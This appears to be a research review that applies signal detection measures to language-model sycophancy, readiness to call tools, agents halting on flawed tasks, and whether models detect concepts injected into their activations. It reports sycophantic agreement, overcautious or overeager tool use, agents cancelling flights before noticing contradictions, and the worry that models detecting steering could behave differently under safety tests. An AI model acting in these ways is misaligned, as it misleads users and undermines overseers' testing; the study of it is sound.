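Buchan repeated part of the test with two other prompts, using the same steering vector at half the strength. One prompt asked neutrally whether the model agreed with the statement, and the other told the model that it was an expert giving an honest assessment. The table shows how often the model agreed.

| Wording | Opinions, unsteered | Opinions, steered | True facts, unsteered | True facts, steered |
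|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 93% | 41% | 100% | 97% |
| Neutral | 5% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Expert | 2% | 2% | 100% | 93% |

The casual wording had produced nearly all of the sycophancy. Removing it worked better than steering and did not reduce agreement with true facts. Steering reduced that agreement by 30% under the neutral wording, where there was almost no sycophancy left to remove, and by 3% under the casual wording.

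Buchan suggests that the casual setting partly protects agreement with facts. The expert wording counts against this, since it elicited even less sycophancy than the neutral wording but reduced agreement with facts by only 7%. The test also used only three true statements, each asked ten times. The whole loss under neutral wording was therefore nine answers, which could all have come from one fragile statement.

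### Two kinds of agreement inside the model

In Buchan's analysis, the activations for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with facts occupied different regions, but the steering vector overlapped with both about equally. This is unsurprising, because the vector was built by contrasting all agreement with all disagreement. The difference between the regions may reflect topic, since one set of activations came mostly from questions about pets, drinks and seasons and the other from questions about science and history.

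Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, avoided this problem by using the same questions for sycophantic and genuine agreement and changing only whether the user's claim was true. They also kept only questions that the model could answer correctly by itself. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about .99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). By layer 25 the similarity was about .07. Buchan's vector came from layer 8, which may be too early to separate the two, although layers don't correspond exactly between models.

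Vennemeyer and colleagues steered a model along the sycophantic direction, which changed sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers. The largest side effect on genuine agreement or praise averaged 1.0 point. But the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim in this test, so steering could only make it more sycophantic. This added false alarms without adding hits, which is a loss of discrimination. The experiment shows that sycophantic and genuine agreement can change separately, but a useful intervention has to reduce sycophantic agreement while preserving genuine agreement.

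Other evidence suggests that this will be difficult. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopt a suggestion from a user and from a source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 appears far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5 because it adopted 21% of users' suggestions, against 78% for Sonnet, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from the more credible source, against 98% for Sonnet. If following the credible source counts as a hit and following the user as a false alarm, d′ is 0.19 for Opus and 1.28 for Sonnet. This d′ measures sensitivity to how credible a source seems, not to whether its suggestion is correct.

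Prompts and steering against sycophancy lowered both rates. Shapira and colleagues also set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two small open models, choosing the weights using only examples in which the model gave way to a user. The models then gave way less often and performed about as well as before on general tasks, but they accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources.

### Interventions that improved discrimination

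Training has produced real gains in some cases. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some pairs taught the model to keep a correct answer when a user objected without evidence, and others taught it to correct a wrong answer when given evidence. But training Llama-3.1-8B on only the first kind, with fact-checking questions, reduced unsupported changes by 32.9 percentage points and justified changes by 53.7.

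Training on both kinds worked better. On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, the same model's rate of unsupported changes was 46.9 points lower and its rate of justified changes was 13.5 points higher. This is a gain in discrimination, because false alarms fell and hits rose. Both behaviours improved in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. However, the evidence in these tests always supported the right answer, so a model could do well by accepting any informative passage. A test with misleading passages would show whether it does.

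Ma and colleagues also tried steering with two vectors, one for each behaviour, after removing the part they shared. The number of settings that increased justified changes without increasing unsupported ones rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. In the best setting for Llama-3.1-8B, unsupported changes fell by 9.4 points and justified ones rose by 1.5 to 4.5 points, depending on whether the evidence came as a reference note or the user's own claim. Picking the best of many settings probably overstates the benefit.

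A simpler change is to let the model write a longer reply before it settles on an answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and then objected to every answer, right or wrong, without giving a reason. On science questions, with replies of up to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 3.6% of its right answers and corrected 21.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it still abandoned 3.6% but corrected 49.6%. On a broader set of questions, the longer limit raised the share of right answers abandoned from 8.4% to 13.6%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers corrected from 12.3% to 43.2%. With corrections counted as hits and abandoned right answers as false alarms, d′ on these questions rose from 0.22 to 0.93.

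Steering the same model reduced how often it abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but also reduced how often it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. Lee did not let the model reason before it answered in that test, so steering might be more selective when the model can write a full reply.

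## Deciding when to act: moving the criterion on purpose

Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, do almost equally well on a test of when to call a tool (a program, such as a weather service, that a model can run by writing a request in a set format). Their balanced accuracies are .65 and .64. With calling as the positive response, Dong and colleagues measured criteria of +0.76 for gemma-2-9b, which rarely calls a tool, and −0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini, which usually does. Combined with the accuracies, these criteria imply that gemma-2-9b calls a tool in about 40% of the cases that need one and 10% of those that don't, while Phi-3.5-mini does so in about 86% and 58%. Both models have a d′ close to 1, so they differ mainly in how readily they call tools.

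*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) uses 3,652 requests that a model cannot answer from memory. For 1,295 of them, a listed tool fits and the model should call it. For 1,062, the right tool is listed but the user has left out a detail it needs, so the model should ask for it. For the other 1,295, no listed tool can do the job, as when a user wants a student's grades and the only tool searches student records. Nearly two-thirds of the requests are noise cases, where the model should not call a tool, so balanced accuracy is a fairer score here than plain accuracy.

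Steering against sycophancy mostly changed how readily models agreed, although its purpose was better judgment. Dong and colleagues set out to change readiness alone.

### A fixed scale for the evidence

The criterion c is measured from the midpoint between a test's own signal and noise cases, so values from two tests don't share a zero point. Dong and colleagues built the FlipAct test to provide a shared one. Each question describes a physical situation, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a certain tool would be a wise way to return it to normal.

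The situation has a state v, which is 0 when everything is normal. The tool has a direction δ (+1 or −1) and a strength μ from 1 to 3, and using it moves the state to v + δμ. The evidence score is how much closer to normal the tool leaves things:

ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

The right answer is yes only if ΔU is above zero. A humidifier adds two steps of moisture and an industrial dehumidifier removes three, which gives four questions:

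| Room | Humidifier | Industrial dehumidifier |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry (v = −2) | 2 − 0 = +2, yes | 2 − 5 = −3, no |
| Dangerously wet (v = +3) | 3 − 5 = −2, no | 3 − 0 = +3, yes |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what the two machines do. Which machine helps depends only on the state of the room, so a model that always answers in favor of humidifiers gets one of the two humidifier questions wrong.

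The main set has 1,880 questions, and the answer to half of them is yes. Two language models annotated each tool's direction and strength, and the formula uses these annotations to determine the answers. When a model from another family repeated some of the annotations, it assigned exactly the same strength to only two-thirds of the tools. Errors at that rate would barely change how the tested models rank, but would make them look slightly more ready to act than they are.

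Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The slope a is the model's sensitivity, and τ is its criterion, the score at which the curve crosses 50%. A positive τ means the model answers yes less often than the rule warrants. For Qwen3-8B, a is 0.44 and τ is +2.78, so the curve predicts that the model answers yes 42% of the time at a score of +2 and 11% at −2.

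### Results for 44 models

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity (*a*) generally rose with size within a family, for example from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion in Qwen3. Across 18 models, *a* correlated at about .7 with d′ on three other tests of when to act, including When2Call, so it seems to measure more than knowledge of household equipment. On a fourth, When2Tool, the correlation was close to zero.

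The answers were sufficient to determine the criterion for 21 models, 18 of which were conservative. Model size did not determine the criterion, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B with the same number of parameters had τ values of +2.18 and −1.10.

Models responded to the sign of the evidence but not its size. The table gives the median share of yes answers for the 21 models.

| ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
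|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers | .14 | .17 | .13 | .40 | .43 | .52 | .46 |

The jump comes between −1 and 0, one step earlier than it should under the rule. A score of 0 means the tool overshoots, as when an ice bath leaves a slightly hot person slightly cold. Models accepted such actions about as often as helpful ones. This could be a fault in the rule, since someone who runs a powerful dehumidifier in a slightly damp room can switch it off once the room is dry.

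The finding that most models are conservative also depends on the rule. The models approved only about half of the helpful actions, but a sensible person might also doubt that someone who is very hot should take an ice bath. Dong and colleagues did not test people. They did try five other wordings, such as asking whether the tool was appropriate, and at least 15 of 16 models stayed conservative under each.

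A further difficulty is that τ partly reflects sensitivity. Because models respond only to the sign, the curve is in effect drawn through two points, one for harmful actions and one for helpful ones. If k is the curve's slope in z units, D is the distance between the two groups' average scores and M is the midpoint, then d′ = kD and c = k(τ − M). Dividing one by the other gives

τ = M + D × c/d′

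In FlipAct, M is −0.09 and D is 3.22, and this formula reproduces the fitted values almost perfectly (correlation .999). A model with a c of 0.5 would therefore have a τ of 1.52 if its d′ is 1 and 0.72 if its d′ is 2. Within several families, τ falls as models grow, but some of that fall comes from better discrimination rather than greater willingness to act. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of yes answers stays below one half at every score, so τ is an extrapolation and its sign is more reliable than its size.

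### Reluctance to act, or a preference for No

A model biased toward the word No will also get a high τ. To separate this bias from a bias against acting, Dong and colleagues asked 16 models the same questions with the meaning reversed, such as "Is using the humidifier a mistake?", where No means approving of the action. A model biased against acting should switch to Yes, while one biased toward the word No will keep answering No and so appear to favor acting.

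If τ_d stands for reluctance to act and b for the preference for No, the ordinary wording measures τ_d + b and the reversed wording measures τ_d − b. The average of the two results is τ_d, and half the difference is b. The table shows four of the models. Values beyond ±3 lie outside the range of the scores, so only their sign means much.

| Model | Ordinary wording | Reversed wordings | τ_d | b |
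|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +1.46 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.93 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

Qwen3.5-27B, GLM-4-32B and two smaller Qwen3.5 models answered No most of the time, whether the question asked if an action was wise or if it was a mistake. Their apparent caution about tools was almost entirely a preference for the word "No". The other twelve models remained conservative after the correction for this preference. Phi-4, for example, usually answered No when asked if an action was wise and Yes when asked if it was a mistake.

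The split between τ_d and b is rough because the method assumes that reversing a question changes only which word means act. Negative questions are also harder to answer, and two models answered them too erratically for a reliable fit. A model can still be reluctant without preferring a word, as JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, had a τ of +1.35 and no measurable preference.

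### Steering toward action, and away from it

Dong and colleagues trained a probe to predict a model's own Yes and No answers to FlipAct from its activations. They then steered the model on When2Call by adding the probe's direction to its activations. The procedure never uses the correct answers, so it has no obvious way to teach the model which actions are warranted.

Steering increased Qwen3-8B's tool calls from 244 to 251 on the 300 requests that needed a tool, and from 90 to 110 on the 300 that did not. Its criterion c fell from −0.18 to −0.32 and its d′ from 1.41 to 1.32. Accuracy dropped by 2.2 percentage points because the model already called tools too readily.

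Of 16 models, 11 became significantly more ready to call. Only four of those also passed stricter checks. These required a steady response to steering strength, a shift at least three times as large as random vectors of the same size produced, and at least half of the shift remaining after known directions for refusal, sycophancy and engagement were removed from the vector.

The stability of d′ is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dong and colleagues selected for it. They used the steering strength with the lowest criterion among those that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. For a model with a d′ of 1.6, that allows a loss of 0.4, nearly as much as the gain from change B in the chatbot example. Mistral-Small-24B probably lost discrimination. Steering moved its c from +0.39 to −0.13, which is closer to neutral and should have raised its accuracy, but accuracy fell by 3.2 points.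 In another test of steering on When2Call, the same model lost 17% of its d′.

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered in the other direction in *To Call or Not to Call*. They tested six small models that called a tool in 92% to 99% of the When2Call cases that needed one, but also in 58% to 98% of the cases where the user had left out a detail. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler features, to find features associated with calling and not calling. When the two groups of features were equally active, the models still tended to call. Shi and colleagues estimated this offset and subtracted it by steering.

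They interpret the offset as a bias toward calling that doesn't depend on the evidence. That reading assumes that equal activity means equal evidence, which need not be true, as some features may simply run at higher values than others. The effect on behaviour is clearer. The d′ and c values here are calculated from the rates Shi and colleagues report for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy |
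|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | .965 | .624 | 1.49 | −1.06 | 69.9% |
| Steered | .917 | .454 | 1.50 | −0.64 | 75.0% |
| Prompt to ask for missing details | .677 | .206 | 1.28 | +0.18 | 73.0% |

This is among the purest criterion shifts reported. On the other Qwen model and both Ministral models, steering also changed d′ by less than 0.03, and it raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.7 points. The prompt lowered d′ on all four Qwen and Ministral models, by 0.12 to 0.42. Steering did not help the two Gemma models, which called a tool for nearly everything. One hardly changed and the other got slightly worse.

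### Training a model to imitate its steered copy

Steering has to run every time the model does, while training on a steered copy makes the shift permanent. Dong and colleagues did this with four models:

1. Average the model's activations over the questions it answers Yes, and subtract the average over those it answers No.
2. Add this vector at various strengths, and keep the strength that moves τ furthest while a and d′ stay close to their original values.
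3. Record the steered copy's probabilities for the next word at the point where it answers each of 940 FlipAct questions.
4. Train the unsteered original to give the same probabilities.

For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct answers instead. The table gives results on another 940 questions, which share no tools or situations with the training set.

| Model | a: before | a: imitation | a: labels | τ: before | τ: imitation | τ: labels |
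|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

Imitation lowered τ in all four models, though the change in gemma-3-12b fell just short of significance. Accuracy rose by one to five points. Imitating a copy steered with a random vector had little effect, but this is a weak control because random vectors of the same size hardly disturb the answers. Dong and colleagues therefore also steered with random vectors strong enough to disturb the answers as much as the chosen direction did. Half of these left τ roughly unchanged, and the other half made the model give the same answer every time.

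No model's sensitivity changed significantly. An equivalence test limited the change in a to ±0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b but was inconclusive for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Mistral's estimated change was −0.17 with a standard error of about 0.10, which is compatible with either no loss or a loss of more than half its sensitivity.

The AUC results are more reassuring. Dong and colleagues calculated AUCs from the trained models' logit margins on five other tests, and all the changes were equivalent to zero within ±.02 for all four models. On FlipAct, Qwen3-8B ranked the warranted use of a tool above the unwarranted use of the same tool in 69% of pairs before training and 68% to 69% after.

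One of the five tests, QuestBench, also shows how a single pair of rates can mislead. It asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve it. After imitation, Qwen3-8B's AUC on this test fell by .012, but its d′ rose by 0.72 (95% interval +0.54 to +0.93). Because the spreads were unequal, the slope of the model's ROC curve, in z units, was 1.42 instead of 1, so d′ rises by 0.42 for every unit that z(FA) rises. The training raised z(FA) by about 1.6, which accounts for 0.68 of the rise in d′ without any improvement in discrimination.

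### How much of the shift was a preference for Yes

On a yes/no test, a model that becomes readier to act looks the same as one that becomes readier to say Yes. Dong and colleagues therefore also asked the trained models the reversed questions, and split the change in how often the models approved of an action into two parts. As before, the average change over the two wordings reflects readiness to act, and half the difference between the wordings reflects a preference for saying Yes.

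| Model | Change, ordinary wording | Change, reversed wordings | Readiness to act | Preference for Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +.30 | −.11 | +.09 | +.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +.07 | −.03 | +.02 | +.05 |
| gemma-3-12b | +.09 | −.11 | −.01 | +.10 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +.21 | −.03 | +.09 | +.12 |

The preference for Yes is the larger part in every model, and in gemma-3-12b it is all there is.

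Two other tests, When2Call and the function-calling tasks in BFCL-miss-func, have no Yes answer for a model to prefer. On both tests, imitation moved the criterion slightly toward acting. On When2Call, c fell by 0.04 to 0.07, compared with 0.55 to 1.97 on QuestBench. For a model like Qwen3-8B, a fall of 0.05 raises the share of requests on which it calls a tool by one to two percentage points.

To test whether even this came from a learned preference for Yes, Dong and colleagues trained two models to imitate a copy whose only change was a constant added to the score for Yes. On the yes/no tests, this constant-offset version moved the criterion at least as far as the steered version. On When2Call and BFCL-miss-func, the steered version moved it further in both models, although in Qwen3-8B the constant-offset version still moved it half to three-quarters as far. So imitation transfers some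 general readiness to act, but only a little, and the comparison rests on only two models.

### What correct answers add

Unlike imitation, training on the correct answers raised a by 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 points, and brought τ close to zero. Shuffling the answers among similar questions reversed the gain, so the models learned from the answers, not the format. Some of the improvement may come from learning the rule's debatable treatment of overshoots. Overshoots make up an eighth of the questions, and a typical model accepts 40% of them, so they could explain about 5 points of the accuracy gain.

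The gain did not carry over from FlipAct to the other tests. On those, d′ rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled answers produced changes of similar size. Dong and colleagues suggest that training on examples about humidifiers and ice baths adds little to a model's ability to decide when to call software.

Training on tool calls themselves can improve that decision. Ross and colleagues trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on examples of when to call, ask or decline, and tested them on a separate benchmark. Adding the examples to the 8-billion model's ordinary training cut unneeded calls from 64% to 39%, but it also cut the share of needed calls the model got right from 62.2% to 57.5%, which could be a threshold shift. Training on pairs of better and worse replies cut unneeded calls to 22% and kept the share of needed calls it got right about the same, at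 62.5%, which looks like a gain in discrimination. However, half of the pairs taught the model to fill in calls accurately, which may have hidden some loss of needed calls.

### When a lower criterion helps

If the spreads are equal, a model's balanced accuracy is

½[Φ(d′/2 − c) + Φ(d′/2 + c)]

When acting is right in half the cases, accuracy is highest at c = 0. With a d′ of 1.4, it is .76 at c = 0 and .71 at c = +0.7 or −0.7. Pushing a model toward acting should therefore raise its accuracy only if the model began too conservative and the push doesn't go too far.

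The imitation results follow this rule closely. Balanced accuracy rose by 1 to 6 points in all ten combinations of model and outside test where the model began conservative. It fell or hardly changed in the 13 where the model began permissive. Mistral-Small-24B lost almost 10 points on When2Tool, where it already said yes to nearly every case that warranted it and could only add false alarms. On QuestBench, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 4 points even though its c went from +0.71 to −1.26, contrary to the equal-spread formula. Its lopsided ROC curve explains the exception.

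A developer therefore has to check which way a model errs on the task at hand and can't infer this from FlipAct. Across models, τ was unrelated to c on three of four other tests. Qwen3.5-9B is conservative on FlipAct, with a τ of +2.88, but it calls tools too readily on When2Call. Its criterion there is −0.52 when it picks from four prewritten replies and −1.06 when it writes its own reply in Shi and colleagues' version.

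Fifty labelled examples from the target task are usually enough to choose which direction to steer. When Dong and colleagues steered five models toward acting regardless of the task, balanced accuracy fell in 12 of 25 combinations of model and test. When they used fifty examples to choose the direction and strength, or to decide not to steer, it fell in one combination and rose in five. Adding a constant, chosen in the same way, to the score for one answer worked as well as steering on tests with a fixed set of answers, and it never lowered accuracy. Steering is therefore worth using mainly when a model replies in free text.

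The same rule holds for more capable systems. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of office and household tasks with simulated tools. In each pair, one version is sound and the other has a single flaw, such as contradictory instructions or a broken verification tool, that should make the model stop and say so. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first, each getting both versions right in 59% of pairs. But Gemini completed 90% of the sound tasks and stopped on 65% of the flawed ones, while Claude completed 77% and stopped on 79%.

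Liu and colleagues then gave three models additional instructions about restraint. They treat stopping as the positive response, but this report treats acting as positive, so the signs of c are reversed here.

| Model | Instructions | d′ | c | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 1.49 | −0.85 | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strong | 1.90 | −0.24 | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 1.32 | −0.76 | 36.9% |
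| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strong | 1.80 | −0.40 | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 1.73 | −0.01 | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strong | 1.77 | +0.65 | 51.2% |

The instructions helped the two models that acted too readily and hurt Claude, which had started almost neutral. They may also have improved discrimination in Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek, but both gains are barely distinguishable from zero, because with this many tasks the 95% interval for each change in d′ is about ±0.4. The strong instructions also name the kinds of flaw in the test, for example by telling the model never to guess missing details, so a general appeal to caution might not have the same effect.

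An agent that works in several steps can also act before it has the relevant evidence. When seven of the models were asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, they cancelled the flight and noticed the contradiction only afterwards. A stricter criterion would not have helped unless it also made them read the whole request before acting.

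## Do models detect concepts injected into their activations?

In the cases so far, researchers steered or prompted a model and then measured how it judged something else, such as a photograph or a user's claim. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic steered models and asked them whether they detected the steering. If a model can report changes in its own activations, its reports might help people monitor it. But it might also detect when a safety test relies on steering, and behave differently.

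Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a method called concept injection:

1. Record the model's activations after a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for the same request with other words. The difference is the concept vector for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and will do so on some trials.
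3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. On injection trials, add the concept vector while the model reads the question and replies. On control trials, add nothing.

Injection trials are the signal cases, control trials are the noise cases, and "yes" is the positive response. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best layer and strength. None of the ordinary Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. Any claim to detect a thought counted as a false alarm, but a success required the model to report the injection before mentioning the concept and to name the right concept. The 20% therefore excludes replies that said yes but named the wrong concept.

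### The intervention is also the signal

A system prompt applies to both safe and unsafe requests, so one that only makes a model more willing to refuse raises false alarms along with hits. In concept injection, the researcher steers the model only on the signal cases, so steering that only makes the model more willing to report an injection can raise hits without raising false alarms.

Suppose a vector adds 5 to the Yes-minus-No margin of any question. Margins rise on injection trials but not on control trials, so the hit rate goes up while the false-alarm rate stays the same, and both d′ and the AUC improve even though the model has detected nothing. The AUC is normally unaffected by response bias, but only if the bias applies equally to signal and noise trials.

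Researchers therefore need control questions, which they ask under the same injection and to which the right answer is no. The quantity of interest is how much further the injection moves the detection question than the control question:

net effect = (change in detection margin) − (change in control margin)

Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers. This looked like good evidence against a general push towards yes, but critics replied that counting yes answers is too crude a check.

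### "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, tried a simplified version of the experiment on Mistral-Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters, and on smaller Qwen and Llama models. Without steering, the models answered no when asked whether they detected an injected thought. With enough steering they sometimes answered yes, but they also began to answer yes when asked whether 1+1=3. The logit margins for the two questions followed the same pattern across layers and steering strengths.

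Steering raised Mistral-Small's margins on the detection and arithmetic questions in much the same way, but the detection margin crossed zero at a lower strength. At a moderate strength, the model therefore answered yes to the detection question and no to the arithmetic one, which would have looked like a success to anyone counting only the answers.

Godet's explanation is that the injection confuses the model. A model that firmly answers no has a very negative margin of yes over no, and scrambling its activations tends to move that margin towards zero, whatever the question.

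In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026; first version December 2025), Hahami, Sinha and colleagues measured this more systematically in Llama-3.1-8B. Without injection, the model's average margin on the detection question was −3.96. The strongest injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19, but also raised the margin on unrelated questions, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the change on the detection question minus the change on the unrelated questions averaged −0.01.

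The same experiment produced a "detection accuracy" of 97.3%. Hahami and colleagues counted a trial as detected if injection raised its margin, which nearly any vector that favours yes will do. The model would usually still have answered no, because the margin was still negative after injection (−3.96 + 3.19 = −0.77).

Three of the same researchers later reported nearly identical statistics for the same model but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), the signals for the detection question and for "1+1=3" correlated at .999, and they took this to show that the yes answers were genuine. A correlation can't show that, because a general push towards yes would also make the two signals rise and fall together. The test is whether the shifts are equal in size, as they were in the earlier paper.

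### What percentages hide

Percentages near 0% hide changes in the evidence, as percentages near 100% did in Buchan's sycophancy test. A model that has to choose between yes and no says yes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is its margin for yes over no. The table shows how two uninteresting effects would change the answers to five invented questions. A uniform push adds 4 to every margin, and confusion shrinks every margin by 80%.

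| Question | Margin | Yes before | Yes after uniform push | Yes after confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected thought? | −5 | 0.7% | 27% | 27% |
| Plain fact, answer no | −12 | 0.0006% | 0.03% | 8% |
| Common misconception | −3 | 5% | 73% | 35% |
| Matter of taste | 0 | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| Plain fact, answer yes | +12 | 99.9994% | 100% | 92% |

The uniform push raises both margins by 4, but it moves the detection question by 26 percentage points and the plain fact by only 0.03. A researcher who counted yes answers to plain facts, as Lindsey did, would see no bias.

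Using logits fixes this when the injection shifts every margin equally, but not when it causes confusion, which raises the margin by 4.0 on the detection question and by 9.6 on the plain factual question. The control questions should therefore also have about the same margin in favour of no as the detection question when nothing is injected. Reversing the question, as Dong and colleagues did for tool use, would reveal a preference for the word yes but not confusion, because confusion moves the margin towards zero whichever answer the model favours.

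In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, Vogel (2025) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injected vector before asking whether the model detected an injected concept. The prompt included a passage arguing that language models can introspect. Injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.757% to 53.1%. On control questions, that probability rose from 0.001% to 0.005%.

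In percentage points, the detection question moved about 13,000 times as far as the controls. In logits, it still moved about three times as far, with a shift of about 5.0 compared with 1.6. A uniform shift of 5.0 logits would have raised the controls to about 0.15%, a tiny change in percentage points but thirty times the probability Vogel observed. The threefold ratio is rough because a probability printed as 0.001% could be anything from 0.0005% to 0.0015%.

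Vogel had also removed every control question that the unsteered model had more than a 1% chance of answering yes to, in order to exclude questions that confused the model. But the questions just above that cutoff would have been the best match for the detection question, which had a 0.757% chance of a yes before steering.

### Four kinds of control question

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) is a larger follow-up study of the same model. It used nine concepts and 34 control questions of four kinds. The table gives the largest change in the probability of a "yes" answer.

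| Questions | Example | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts, answer no | Can humans breathe underwater? | under 0.2 points |
| Plain facts, answer yes | Is water made of hydrogen and oxygen? | under 0.2 points |
| Matters of taste | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
| Confusing questions | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |
| Detection | Do you detect an injected thought? | 39.1 points |

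Different kinds of control question count against different explanations. Detection rose from 0.8% to 39.9%, a shift of about 4.4 logits. A uniform push toward yes of that size would raise an evenly balanced question to 99% yes, so the questions about matters of taste are evidence against this explanation, unless their 50% baseline is an average of firm yeses and firm noes. Confusion strong enough to produce the same rise would raise a plain factual question with a margin of −12 to over 25% yes, but answers to the plain factual questions hardly changed, which is evidence against confusion.

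The four confusing questions are more troublesome. The right answer to each is no, but the model was unsure of it, so they match the detection question better than the plain facts do. Under several prompts, injection shifted the model's answers to them more than its answers to the detection question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that injection might cause a diffuse disturbance that affects introspective questions more than factual ones.

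Detection depended heavily on the prompt. With a short prompt, injection raised the probability of yes only from 0.2% to 0.3%, which implies a d′ of 0.13 and a c of 2.8. With the passage about introspection added, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%, for a d′ of 2.15 and a c of 1.3. If the passage had only lowered the threshold for saying yes, the hit rate would have been about 1.1%, assuming equal spreads. So the passage seems to have improved discrimination, unlike most of the system prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested. But when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced it with a poetic text, the model said yes 47% of the time without injection and less often with it.

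### Opposite vectors, same answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests whether a concept vector triggers a yes because it happens to point in a direction that makes the model say yes. If so, the opposite vector should push towards no. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), who include Lindsey, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between their vectors, in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection. Lindsey had likewise found that the negatives of concept vectors worked about as well as the originals, at a somewhat higher strength.

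This is good evidence against a single yes direction, but weaker evidence against confusion, since a large disturbance in any direction could disrupt a habit of saying no. The mechanism Macar and colleagues describe looks a little like that. Certain features, which they call gates, promote the answer No when nothing unusual is happening. An injection activates many weaker features that suppress the gates, allowing the model to say yes. Many of the gates respond to text just before or inside negative answers to questions, so some may contribute to a general habit of saying no. If so, suppressing them should also make the model say yes more often to other questions.

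### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two far larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of injection trials and Llama on 31.7%. These rates exclude garbled or irrelevant replies. Neither model gave a false alarm.

Lederman and Mahowald's plain control questions showed little bias, with some odd exceptions, such as Qwen saying yes 22.7% of the time under injection when asked if it had a special interest in fruits. They also looked at the ratio of yes to no inside the model, which avoids the problem with percentages. In the middle layers, injection raised this ratio 10- to 1,000-fold on detection trials where the model went on to say no, but mostly lowered it on plain control questions.

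They then wrote control questions that imitate the detection question. In one, the researcher claims to be able to give the model the sensation of having hands, says this will happen on half the trials, and asks whether it has hands it can feel. In another, the model has to say whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At layer 30 and the highest strength, injection made Qwen claim to have hands 29% of the time and say yes to the cow question 16% of the time. Injection therefore does push the model towards yes on questions of this form, even though questions about plain facts don't reveal it.

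Both rates are well below the 53.9% for detection at that layer (an average over strengths), and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model is detecting something. But going from 29% to 54% takes only about one logit. If the unsteered model's logit margin for yes over no was one logit lower on the question about hands than on the detection question, an equal push toward yes on both questions would explain the gap. Comparing the two unsteered margins would show whether this is the case, but counting answers can't, because the unsteered model says no to both questions almost every time.

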